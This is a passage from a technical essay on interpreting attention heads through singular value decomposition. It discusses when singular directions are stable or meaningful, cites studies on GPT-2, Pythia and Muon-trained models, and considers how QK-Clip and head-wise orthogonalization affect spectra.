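A large gap between a singular value and its neighbours makes the corresponding direction numerically stable, but it does not imply that a person can interpret the direction or that the model's behaviour depends on it.

A singular direction can easily be stable without being important. If a direction has a singular value of 10, far above the rest, but typical inputs have a component of only 0.01 along it, it adds just 0.1 to the output. A direction with a singular value of 1 and a typical input component of 1 adds ten times as much. A stable direction may also be meaningless to a reader, and a meaningful direction may be unimportant because other heads write the same information. Directions can also be meaningful without being stable. In the head that handles "cat" and "Paris", both associations make sense, but the SVD needn't return either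 one.

Important directions can be unstable too. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) gives an example from gradients. Some memory-saving optimizers keep only the top directions of each gradient and recompute them periodically. Thomas split one batch of training data for a 160-million-parameter model into halves and computed the top 128 directions from each. Only about 39 were reproducible. Near the 128th direction, neighbouring singular values differed by about 0.5%.

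Much of the unreproducible part was real signal. Averaging over N gradients should shrink pure noise in proportion to N^(−1/2), but the weak singular values shrank only as about N^(−1/4). The optimizers work anyway because a freshly drawn set of directions still captures a fairly constant share of the gradient's energy, so the particular axes hardly matter as long as the space they span is good enough.

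Stability and meaning are separate properties, though researchers sometimes treat them as one. *VeFA* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, excludes the low-energy tail of pretrained matrices from part of its analysis because directions there are poorly conditioned and "unlikely to encode stable, semantically meaningful information". Poor conditioning is a good reason not to interpret those directions individually, but it isn't evidence that the space they span is meaningless. Similarly, a steep spectrum makes the top directions stable, but showing that they are meaningful or important requires other evidence.

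### Testing a direction

The quickest test is to compare the gaps around a direction's singular value with a realistic disturbance, the change in the matrix between two nearby checkpoints. The largest singular value of that change is divided by the gap on each side. If both ratios are well below one, the direction can't have turned far. A ratio above one is inconclusive, since the actual turn may still be small. If the second checkpoint isn't available, the relative gap (the distance to the nearest singular value, divided by the direction's own) at least identifies near-ties.

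Another option is to add noise to the weights and recompute the SVD several times. For a QK or OV circuit, the noise should be added to the two thin factor matrices, because adding it to the full product would give the product a higher rank than training could. Rounding the weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is a useful minimum disturbance. Based on the spacing between bfloat16 values that An and colleagues give, rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.4%. A direction that turns substantially under this rounding isn't worth interpreting on its own.

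Taking the absolute value of the cosine between two directions removes the effect of their arbitrary signs, and comparing each old direction with all the new ones shows whether any have swapped places. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) make tables of these cosines to compare a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with versions that had undergone further training. They found nearly the same table for input directions as for output directions, and they interpret this shared rotation as a sign of semantic alignment.

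The pattern may have a simpler explanation. When two singular values are close, any small disturbance turns their input and output directions by nearly the same angle, as in an exact tie. Adding random noise of the same size to the base model would show how much of the pattern needs a semantic explanation.

Even if single directions fail these tests, the space they span may pass them. According to Netlib, a cluster of close singular values far from all the others can have a well-determined space even when its individual vectors are unreliable. Two such spaces can be compared by making the top k output directions of each matrix the columns of U_A and U_B. The singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the k principal angles between the spaces, and all the angles are zero if the spaces coincide. In the "cat" and "Paris" example, each direction in one SVD is 45 degrees from those in the other,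 but both principal angles are zero. The cut at k should fall at a large gap between singular values, but a smooth, flat spectrum may not have one.

Averaging the squared cosines gives a single score, which *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) uses with k = 16. The score is 1 for identical spaces and k/m on average for random ones in m dimensions. In fine-tuning updates to the small language model SmolLM2, it was 0.34 to 0.51 between random seeds but only 0.12 to 0.13 between datasets. The updates' stable ranks were almost identical, so matching spectra don't imply that the singular directions match.

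The random baseline can be high. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares the top 89 directions of a small network's first weight matrix during training with those at the end, using the average cosine without squaring. The score at the start was 0.775, but random spaces score 0.773. It was only 0.837 when the network began to generalize, and reached 0.983 much later. For attention heads, the baseline depends on where the random spaces can lie. For the top 64 output directions of a head with d_h = 128, the squared-cosine baseline is 64/4,096, or under 2%, if the random spaces can lie anywhere in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If the head keeps writing to the same 128-dimensional space, the relevant baseline is 64/128, or 50%.

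Rescaling can also make singular directions look unstable. Transformers usually multiply each coordinate of the residual vector by a learned gain before applying a matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that, for the unembedding, multiplying the gains by any nonzero numbers and dividing the matrix's columns by the same numbers leaves the output unchanged. The singular directions can still change. The same algebra applies to query, key and value matrices, so multiplying the gains into the matrices before comparing checkpoints is safer.

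The residual stream's directions also drift during training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares activations from *Pythia-70m*, a small open language model, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A reconstruction that explained 91% of the variance at its own checkpoint did worse than predicting the mean at the other. After a rotation to align the two checkpoints, it explained 73%. Over such a long interval, a head's singular directions may turn along with the whole residual stream, even if the gaps between their singular values are large, so nearby checkpoints give a cleaner test.

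## Reading what an attention head writes

The OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what a head adds to the residual stream, so its singular directions are a natural place to look for what the head has learned. In 2022, the two researchers whose GPT-2 spectrum plot raised the question of near-ties published a simple way to turn these directions into lists of words. Others have since tried it on more models, all of which predate Muon.

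### From a matrix to a list of words

The method has five steps.

1. Multiply the head's two thin matrices to form W_O W_V.
2. Compute its SVD. Direction i reads along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ.
3. Multiply uᵢ by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number per token in the vocabulary, which is how much writing along uᵢ would raise that token's score in the final prediction.
4. Sort the tokens and read both ends of the list. The sign of uᵢ is arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring tokens matter as much as the highest.
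5. Subtract σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the circuit, run the model, and check whether it now predicts the listed words less often.

The third step, vocabulary projection, treats the head's output as if it went straight to the final prediction, which is a reasonable approximation in the last few layers. In early layers, other heads and feed-forward layers still process what the head wrote, so an unreadable list of tokens may only mean that the projection doesn't suit that layer.

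One can also project vᵢ to see which words a head responds to. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended vocabulary projection to all of a transformer's weights, mostly using GPT-2 medium. On the input side, an exact translation would use an inverse of the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues found that the standard inverse gives long lists of words whose first few entries represent the vector badly. Because people only read the first few entries, the researchers used the transpose of the embedding matrix instead.

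### What the lists contained

The 2022 work examined GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. One head in layer 22 seemed to deal with reading and media. The words listed for its second singular direction were about writing, those for the third and fourth were about recordings, those for the fifth and sixth were about newspapers and journals, and those for the seventh were about social media. For another head in the same layer, the words listed were places, except in one direction, where they were about computer operating systems. Random matrices gave no such clusters.

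The researchers judged 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions in later layers to be readable, but they counted readable directions only in feed-forward matrices. They labelled 960 of those directions by hand, accepting a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and then had GPT-3 label more. Labelling 50 directions in every OV circuit would have meant 19,200 directions and about 100 hours of work. The evidence for OV circuits therefore consists of examples, in which directions often became hard to read after about the thirtieth.

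The top direction was usually one of the least informative. In most heads it separated the most common words in the language from the rarest. So even in a model with a fairly steep spectrum, the direction with the most energy often didn't show what the head was about.

One attention head had a direction for fire-related words. Removing it lowered the model's probability of completing a suitable prompt with "fire" much more than removing the head's other directions did. Removing the same head's "ice" direction made "fire" more likely. But removing a single direction from a single head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many other components write similar information.

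*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) interpreted both the input and output sides of each direction in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Molina found no readable heads in the first layer, one in the sixth, with terms from politics and chemistry, and nine in the last. One head in the last layer mostly handled jobs and industries, and one of its directions read "Dairy" and wrote "USDA", the US agriculture department. Others handled gendered words, place names, or first and last names. Molina looked at only these three layers and judged readability himself, without a scoring rule, so the trend with depth is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

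It helps to compare such readings with what a head does on real prompts. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for several heads in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They gave the model a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and measured whether each head pushed it towards repeating the falsehood or giving the true answer. One head favoured true answers about places and languages, and its directions listed words for places and languages. Another mattered mainly for questions about organizations, but its directions listed words for food, clothing and hobbies. A third head's directions listed words connected with English-speaking Commonwealth countries. A reader could not have predicted from those words that the head favoured the falsehood when the answer was a place and the truth when it was a language.

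### Letting a task choose the directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used an optimization instead of a reader to decide which singular directions matter. They worked with GPT-2 small, the same model as Molina. Its attention layers add constant vectors, called biases, which W_O W_V leaves out. To include them, Ahmad and colleagues append a 1 to the head's input and add a column to the matrix:

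augmented OV = [W_O b_V + b_O/H, W_O W_V]

Here b_V is the head's value bias, b_O is the layer's output bias, and H is the number of heads. The extra column raises the maximum rank from 64 to 65. They build similar augmented matrices for QK circuits and feed-forward layers.

Each singular direction then gets a mask m between 0 and 1. In the OV and feed-forward matrices, a direction with m = 1 receives its normal input. A direction with m = 0 receives the input it would have had on a corrupted prompt, one altered so that the right answer changes. It still writes something typical, but it carries no information about the right answer. (In the QK circuits, the mask just scales the direction down.) The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the masks to minimize

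KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ m

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original model's. The second term pushes the masks towards zero, with a strength set by λ.

They tested three tasks that interpretability researchers often use:

- **Indirect objects:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".
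- **Pronouns:** "So David is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he".
- **Greater-than:** a treaty that began in 1314 should end in a later year.

Very few directions kept a mask above 0.01:

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |
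| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss on the last two tasks as minimal. That description fits the pronoun task better than the greater-than task, where the exact-match rate is only a third. But exact match is a harsh measure for the greater-than task, because many years would be correct.

The learned masks preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did. Even in GPT-2, then, the size of a direction's singular value was a poor guide to whether a task used that direction.

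The pronoun task shows that a direction with a large singular value can matter less than one with a smaller value. The top direction of one head in the last layer has a singular value of 22.07 and projects onto "herself", "Her" and "hers", but its mask is almost zero. The head's average input along it is 0.755 for masculine prompts and 0.774 for feminine ones. Multiplied by the singular value, the difference changes the output by only about 0.4. The top direction of a head in the previous layer has a singular value of just 9.15, but its input averages −0.273 for masculine prompts and 0.652 for feminine ones. The output along it therefore changes by about 8.5, and its mask is 1.

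To test whether such directions cause the model's choice of pronoun, they replaced each direction's input with its average for the opposite gender and added the resulting change directly to the final residual stream. At the directions' natural strength, this flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values brought the rates to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five brought both to 100%. The directions clearly influence pronouns, but they flipped nearly all predictions both ways only when made stronger than they are in the model, and a large enough push along almost any pronoun-related direction might do the same.

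Ahmad and colleagues also found several functions in a single head. Their main example comes from the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The first singular direction responds to the first token of the prompt, the seventh separates names from actions such as "gave", and the twenty-eighth picks out names. On the indirect-object task their masks were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the direction with the smallest singular value of the three had the largest mask.

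### Two associations in one matrix

None of the readings so far comes from a Muon-trained model, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, while Muon appeared in 2024. OpenAI and Pythia's developers very probably used Adam, the standard optimizer at the time. (Ahmad and colleagues mention AdamW, but they used it to train the masks.) What Muon would change therefore has to be worked out from the algebra.

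Wang and colleagues treat value and output matrices as associative memories, which store facts as a sum of outer products:

W = s₁o₁k₁ᵀ + s₂o₂k₂ᵀ + …

When the input is the key vector kᵢ, association i writes the output vector oᵢ with strength sᵢ. This is like an SVD, except that the keys don't have to be perpendicular to each other, and neither do the outputs.

Suppose a head has learned to write "hospital" after reading "doctor", which is common in its training text, and "violin" after reading "luthier", which is rare. Suppose also that the two input vectors are perpendicular and have length one, as do the two output vectors. If the first association has strength 5 and the second has strength 1, the SVD returns exactly these two associations, in that order, and the first has 96% of the energy. If both have strength 1, the SVD may instead return their sum and difference, as in the "cat"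 and "Paris" example, or any other rotation of the pair.

Related words usually have overlapping vectors, however. The table adds two cases in which the two keys have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and so do the two outputs:

| Strengths | Cosine | Singular values | Angle from top direction to common association | Angle from second direction to rare association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0 | 5 and 1 | 0° | 0° |
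| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 5 and 1 | 0.6 | 5.41 and 0.59 | 6° | 43° |
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1.60 and 0.40 | 27° | 63° |

The third row has a steep spectrum and well-defined directions, but the second direction is still 43 degrees from the luthier association. It has to be perpendicular to the first direction, so it can only show the part of "luthier" that "doctor" doesn't share. A steep spectrum therefore guarantees stable directions, but a direction can still mix several associations. Some of the readable clusters in GPT-2 may be such mixtures.

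In the last row, the two associations are equally strong, but the spectrum isn't flat because they overlap. The stronger direction represents what they have in common, and the weaker one represents how they differ. These directions are well determined, but neither is one of the two associations. So even if Muon made every association in a head equally strong, overlaps could still give the OV circuit a steep spectrum, with shared themes at the top.

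Wang and colleagues assume perpendicular vectors in their theory. They checked this on 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, using vectors from its feed-forward layers, and found average angles close to 90 degrees. But the average can be close to 90 degrees even when the vectors for small groups of closely related facts are not perpendicular, and a specialized head is likely to store such groups. A head with a dimension of 128 also can't hold more than 128 mutually perpendicular associations, so if it stores thousands, some must overlap.

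### What equal strengths take away

In the first row of the table, reading from the top finds the common association first and the rare one second. In the second row, the strengths are equal, so the directions have no ranking, and each one the SVD happens to return may mix the associations.

The editing test also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the SVD returns the sum and difference directions, and a researcher deletes the sum. "Doctor" then produces half of "hospital" and minus half of "violin". The edit damages both associations and creates a negative link from "doctor" to "violin" that the head never had. If the strengths had been 5 and 1, deleting the top direction would have removed only the link from "doctor" to "hospital".

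Learned masks avoid part of this problem because they don't rank directions by strength. But they keep the singular directions fixed, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a limitation. If a task needs only the association about luthiers but the SVD has split it evenly between two directions, the mask has to keep both. If more directions are tied, it may have to keep many. A Muon-trained head could then appear to spread a task over dozens of directions when it uses only one, which isn't among the singular directions.

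Splitting the OV circuit without an SVD doesn't help much either. Dar and colleagues also split each OV circuit into "subheads", which pair one row of W_V with the matching column of W_O. These pairs depend on the head's internal coordinates. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so individual coordinates could become meaningful. But if we rotate the internal coordinates of a Muon-trained head, every Muon update rotates with them, and the distribution of the random starting weights stays the same. In a head without value biases, Muon therefore gives us no reason to expect any single subhead to be meaningful.

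### What equal strengths make easier to find

Equal strengths can also make a rare association easier to find. Suppose a researcher gives the head the key for "luthier" and looks at the output directly. This test uses the whole matrix, so the result doesn't depend on which axes the SVD returns. In the overlapping example with strengths 5 and 1, the output scores 3.6 for "hospital" and 2.8 for "violin". The common association scores higher because "luthier" overlaps with "doctor". With equal strengths, the scores are 1.2 and 1.36, so "violin" comes first.

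Molina ran a test of this kind on the 100 most common English nouns. In the first layer, most heads seemed to preserve a word's meaning, even though he couldn't read any of their singular directions. Heads that copy their input would produce this pattern, because copying everything equally gives a flat spectrum and makes the singular directions arbitrary. But he added each head's output to the original word vector before looking up the nearest words, so a head that wrote almost nothing would also have seemed to preserve the meaning. Looking up the head's output alone would separate the two explanations. The main drawback of testing words one at a time is that the researcher has to think of "luthier" first, whereas reading singular directions can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

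There is some evidence that Muon makes rare associations stronger. Wang and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Adam and Muon both reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often, but Muon did substantially better on those who appeared rarely. As with the loss on web text, most of the benefit came from applying Muon to the OV and feed-forward matrices. The experiment measured how well the models answered questions, so it doesn't show which matrices held the facts or whether the facts can be read from those matrices.

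The difference in strength between common and rare associations may also be smaller in practice than 5 to 1. In Wang and colleagues' one-layer experiments, the gap between the best- and worst-learned facts grew at first under every optimizer, then shrank as the model learned all the facts well. Adam doesn't always learn unevenly, as the earlier example with a diagonal matrix showed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) points out that Adam, like Muon, lacks plain gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest patterns first. The steep case in the table fits plain gradient descent better than it fits Adam.

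Some ways of reading a head don't require ranking its singular directions. The singular directions of a head with dimension 64 all write into the same 64-dimensional space, which stays the same however the SVD rotates its axes. If a head writes mostly place names, many directions in that space may have place names as their top words. A researcher could then say that the head is about places, but would have little reason to say that its third direction is about rivers. One could also rank words by how much of each unembedding vector lies inside the head's space. For comparison, a random vector in a 1,024-dimensional residual stream would have about 6% of its squared length there.

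### The missing comparison

Searches of arXiv found no study that measures how readable OV directions are in matched Muon-trained and Adam-trained models. The closest is *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares activations, the vectors a model computes as it runs, instead of weights. In models with the GPT-2 architecture, the top ten directions of the activations held 86% of the energy with Adam and 83% with Muon, averaged over layers. In a small vision transformer, the figures were 96% and 89%. Muon's activations were more spread out, but ten directions still held most of their energy. A head whose OV circuit has a flat spectrum may therefore still write along only a few directions on real text, because its inputs are concentrated. The study doesn't examine whether people can interpret the directions.

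A direct test would compare two models that differ only in their optimizer and have reached the same loss. Labellers who don't know which model a list came from would score the word lists from each OV circuit. The lists should come from all parts of the spectrum, since the top direction was often uninformative even in GPT-2. The labellers should also score random rotations of each head's own singular directions. This is a fairer control than random matrices, because any direction in a specialized head's output space might look readable. If labellers find the rotated directions just as readable, the lists reflect the head's general topic, and the SVD's choice of axes adds nothing to their readability.

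## Reading where an attention head looks

A QK circuit only produces attention scores, so researchers can't read its singular directions as lists of words that the head writes. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) note that earlier work had found readable singular directions in OV circuits and feed-forward matrices but not in QK circuits. They instead examined which directions a head uses on a particular prompt.

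### An attention score as a sum of matches

The SVD splits the score for a destination vector x and a source vector y into a sum of terms σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y), where uᵢ·x is the match on the query side and vᵢ·y is the match on the key side. As in the OV circuit, a direction with a small singular value can therefore contribute more to the score than one with a large singular value if the tokens match it more strongly.

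A strong match on only one side isn't enough to affect attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example using subcomponents of the query and key matrices instead of singular directions. One query subcomponent is strongly active on copula verbs, such as forms of "be", but on many of them it has no effect on the model. It can affect attention only if a key subcomponent that it interacts with strongly is active at an earlier token.

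### Few terms per prompt

Franco and Crovella studied GPT-2 small on 256 "Mary and John" indirect-object prompts. Each head has 64 singular directions, and each direction contributes one term to the attention score. Whenever a head put more than half its attention on one source token, they computed all the terms and discarded the largest set that summed to zero or less, treating it as noise. Typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. They call this sparse attention decomposition. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used a single direction, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected if it has to compare whole vectors. The counts were also low on ordinary text.

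Positive and negative terms cancel, which makes it less surprising that two or three of the 64 terms are enough to reach the score. With independent random matches and equal singular values, about the four largest terms would typically be enough to reach a score one standard deviation above zero.

The causal tests are stronger evidence. Franco and Crovella traced which earlier heads had written along the selected directions, then removed that part of those heads' output. This almost always weakened the model's preference for the correct name, and adding the same part a second time strengthened it. The edits were small, with a cosine generally above 0.999 between the old and new residual vectors. The most frequent connections included 69% of the heads that an earlier study had identified for this task, though that study had identified only about half of the heads in these connections.

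Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, measured attention scores on an indirect-object prompt throughout Pythia-160M's training and found that the scores came to depend on fewer singular directions. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to account for how far the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. As the missing baseline, they rotated the singular directions at random but kept the singular values, and the sparsity disappeared. The largest terms in the scores also often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A few dominant singular values therefore can't explain the sparsity in these heads.

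They also used a toy model to study why singular directions would match what a head looks for. If a head should attend only when one feature is present at the destination and another at the source, the ideal QK circuit has a single nonzero singular value, and the corresponding singular directions are those two features, adjusted for correlations with other features. The singular directions still matched the features in a larger experiment with 20 feature pairs, but the researchers had given the pairs target scores that fell evenly from 26 to 7. The singular values followed these targets, so the task created the gaps that let the SVD separate the pairs. With equal targets and perpendicular features, the ideal circuit would have tied singular values, as in the "cat" and "Paris" example.

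### Circuits for individual prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refines the tracing method into ACC++ and applies it to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2 2B. For a head that attends strongly from one token to another, ACC++ works as follows.

1. Split the destination's residual vector into the parts that each earlier component wrote.
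2. Project each part onto each query direction uᵢ. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention fraction, taking the softmax into account.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the most influential, until the attention fraction falls below a threshold.

The same procedure on the source side uses the key directions vᵢ. Repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote the selected signals gives a circuit for that one prompt.

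Most of the signals used a single singular direction. On indirect-object prompts, the circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small, 147 in Pythia and 215 in Gemma, compared with 639, 354 and 7,086 under an earlier version of the method. Removing the selected signals necessarily reduces the head's attention, because the method selects them for that effect. Removing some of them also often changed how well the model did the task, which is a more independent check.

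Franco, Rohr and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal. In a statistical test, the descriptions distinguished text that activates the signal from random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The circuits also varied within a single task, depending heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia. A fixed list of each head's top directions would miss this variation.

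### Heads as channels

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the QK and OV readings and treat a head as a channel from the source token to the destination. Information passes only if the destination matches a query direction, the source matches both the paired key direction and an input direction of the OV circuit, and all the singular values involved are non-negligible.

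Cho and colleagues used a language model to describe the top three query, key and value directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head, the second query direction responded to words about festivals, and its paired key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. Setting the pair's singular value to zero, from 5.05, disrupted the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". They rely on such edits because, as they note, automatic descriptions can look convincing even for random directions.

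If a head's singular values were all equal, requiring them to be non-negligible would not exclude any directions. Choosing the top three would be arbitrary, and in a head with 64 directions they would hold only 5% of the energy. The channel description would still be correct, since it follows from the formula for attention, but we could no longer use the singular values to shorten it.

### A head with no strongest pair

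Suppose the rows of a head's query matrix are perpendicular and all have length a, and the rows of its key matrix are perpendicular and all have length b:

W_Q W_Qᵀ = a²I and W_K W_Kᵀ = b²I

If Ω = W_QᵀW_K is the QK circuit, then

ΩΩᵀ = W_Qᵀ(W_K W_Kᵀ)W_Q = b²W_QᵀW_Q = a²b²P,

where P is the projection onto the space that the rows of W_Q span. The eigenvalues of ΩΩᵀ are the squared singular values of Ω, and a projection's eigenvalues are all one or zero. The circuit therefore has d_h singular values equal to ab, and the rest are zero.

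Such a head can still be selective, because each direction u in its query space has one best-matching key direction, v = Ωᵀu/(ab). But these pairs are all equally strong, so an SVD can return any of them first. One valid SVD pairs each row of W_Q with the corresponding row of W_K, and mixing the rows of both matrices with the same rotation gives infinitely many others.

A head's QK circuit is perfectly flat whenever its query and key matrices are sets of rows from orthogonal matrices, up to scale. For an orthogonal matrix Q, QQᵀ = I. The entry of QQᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of rows i and j of Q, so every row has length one and any two different rows are perpendicular. The same is true of any subset of the rows. If a layer's stacked query and key matrices were both orthogonal, every head in the layer would therefore have a perfectly flat QK circuit.

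### Why trained heads only approach this limit

Heads start out fairly close to the limit under any optimizer. A random 128 × 4,096 matrix has nearly perpendicular rows of nearly equal length, because random vectors in many dimensions rarely overlap much. For two such matrices, the nonzero singular values of the QK circuit all lie between about 0.68 and 1.39 times the value they would share in the ideal case. A nearly flat QK spectrum could therefore mean the head hasn't learned much, so it's worth comparing the spectrum with the same head's spectrum at the start of training.

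Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, give a reason why Muon might keep weights near the limit. They show that Muon with weight decay λ minimizes the loss subject to a ceiling of 1/λ on every singular value. (With the shape factor c from earlier, the ceiling becomes c/λ.) At the points to which training converges, the weights W and the gradient G satisfy

‖G‖_tr + ⟨λW, G⟩ = 0,

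where ‖G‖_tr is the sum of the gradient's singular values and ⟨λW, G⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the gradient of a head's query matrix still has full rank at that point, this equation forces every singular value of W up to the ceiling, and the spectrum is perfectly flat. But if the gradient is zero, any spectrum below the ceiling satisfies the equation. If the gradient is zero in only some directions, only the others have to reach the ceiling.

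The theorem also assumes that training continues indefinitely with ever smaller steps. Real runs stop, and as described above, their updates keep changing direction and Newton–Schulz makes their singular values only approximately equal. Wang and colleagues found that query and key matrices had flatter singular value spectra with Muon, but they measured the two matrices separately, and the product can have a steeper spectrum.

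### Sparse weights and sparse inputs

A score can have few large terms for two reasons. A few singular values of the weights may be much larger than the rest, in which case the same directions tend to dominate on every prompt. Or the two tokens may match strongly along only a few directions, which can differ between prompts. A flat spectrum rules out the first reason but not the second.

Cho and colleagues use the weights to choose which directions to read, then use inputs to interpret them. Franco and Crovella and both follow-up studies choose directions by their contribution on a prompt, so no singular value needs to stand out. The learned masks of Ahmad and colleagues similarly depend on a task's prompts. These prompt-based methods look better suited to Muon-trained heads, but they still take their axes from the SVD, and those axes are arbitrary when the singular values are equal.

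Suppose four directions all have a singular value of 1, and both tokens have a match of 0.5 along each. The score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, with each direction contributing 0.25. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the tokens' common direction, we get another valid SVD of the same circuit, but now the first term contributes the whole score. A perfectly flat head always allows a rotation that puts the score in one term. If the first query axis lies along the part of x that the head reads, that single term accounts for the destination token's scores for every source token.

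We therefore learn nothing about a perfectly flat head from sparsity on one prompt. Finding one fixed set of axes that makes the scores sparse on many prompts would be informative. We could search for such axes by rotating the query and key directions together, then test them on new prompts. Axes found this way would depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

The SVD of a nearly flat head returns definite axes, but small changes to the weights can turn them a long way. Those axes could still match real features. The random-rotation test can check this if it applies the same rotation to the query and key directions, which barely changes a nearly flat circuit. If the original axes give much sparser scores than the rotated ones, they reflect structure that the spectrum alone doesn't explain. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found that weak directions often contribute most. This is mildly encouraging,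 because the gaps between the weak singular values are small if the values in those heads fall roughly exponentially, as in GPT-2's OV circuits.

### Growing attention scores and QK-Clip

Muon-trained models also differ from GPT-2 in how developers limit their attention scores. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK-Clip to stabilize training under Muon. In a 53-billion-parameter test model trained with ordinary Muon, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000, and scores that large often lead to sudden jumps in the loss.

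After each Muon update, QK-Clip checks the largest score S that each head produced on the current batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key matrices each by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and a largest score of 400, both matrices shrink by half and the QK circuit shrinks to a quarter. Every singular value falls by the same factor, so the singular directions, energy shares and effective rank don't change. The clipping affects only comparisons of absolute singular values between heads or checkpoints.

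During the first 70,000 steps of Kimi K2's training, 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once, and none did after that. Clipping shrinks some heads and not others, so it can make the spectrum of a layer's stacked query matrix less even without changing the shape of any single head's spectrum. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix, so shrinking the key matrix affects all of them. *Motif 3* (2026) accounts for this when it divides the clipping between queries and keys, and uses thresholds of 100 for the main training and 200 for long texts.

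For interpretation, why the scores grow matters more than the clipping. *Kimi K2* points out that normalization limits the length of the input vectors, so very large scores require a large top singular value in W_Q or W_K. Its hypothesis for why Muon makes this more likely is that both the weights and the updates have many strong directions, so an update is more likely to line up with an existing direction and strengthen it. The size of the scores doesn't show whether only the top singular value has grown or all of them have grown together. In the first case the head has a steep spectrum, the opposite of the limiting case, and in the second the spectrum stays flat.

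### Orthogonalizing each head separately

*GLM-5* (2026) describes another way to control attention scores, called Muon Split, which applies head-wise Muon to the value matrices as well as the query and key matrices. With Muon Split, attention scores stayed stable without clipping. The score on the reasoning benchmark BBH rose from 48.9 to 51.8, while the score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.0.

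Other groups had less success with splitting by head. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization*, found that in GPT-2 small it lowered the loss faster at first but ended with a slightly higher loss, 3.2799 compared with 3.2780 without splitting. Orthogonalizing queries and keys in random groups of six heads gave the lowest loss, 3.2722. *Dion3* (2026) calls splitting principled because attention treats each head separately, but reports that it raised the loss throughout training and does not adopt it.

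The shapes of the matrices may explain part of this disagreement. Splitting evens out a head's update only if the heads' combined width exceeds the input width. In GPT-2 small and in the Dion3 experiment, the two widths are equal. GLM-5 uses latent attention, which compresses the inputs into a short latent vector, then expands it into queries, keys and values for every head. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) gives the shapes for a related design, in which a latent vector twice as wide as one head supplies half of the heads. With 64 heads of width 128, a latent vector of width 256 expands into keys for 32 heads, with a combined width of 4,096.

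An orthogonalized update of that size has only 256 nonzero singular values across all 32 heads. Each head's part has an energy (squared Frobenius norm) of 8 on average, and some heads can get much more than others. Orthogonalizing each head's part separately gives every head 128 singular values of one, before any rescaling. So in latent attention, splitting the update by head pushes each head's own matrices closer to the limiting case.

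*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a different reason for splitting, which is that heads differ and benefit from having their gradients rescaled separately. Both explanations could be right. Testing the first would require splitting by head in models that differ only in whether they use latent attention.

### Normalized queries and keys

*DeepSeek-V4* avoids QK-Clip by normalizing each query and key to a standard length, then usually multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. Wang and colleagues normalized queries and keys in their 160-million-parameter model too, and saw no explosion of attention scores. Up to a constant, the score becomes

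xᵀW_Qᵀ D W_K y / (‖W_Q x‖ ‖W_K y‖),

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the products of the query and key gains. The matrix to decompose is therefore W_QᵀDW_K. Its overall scale no longer matters, because doubling W_Q also doubles the denominator. The denominator is the same for every singular direction, so it doesn't affect each direction's share of a score, but it does affect comparisons between source tokens.

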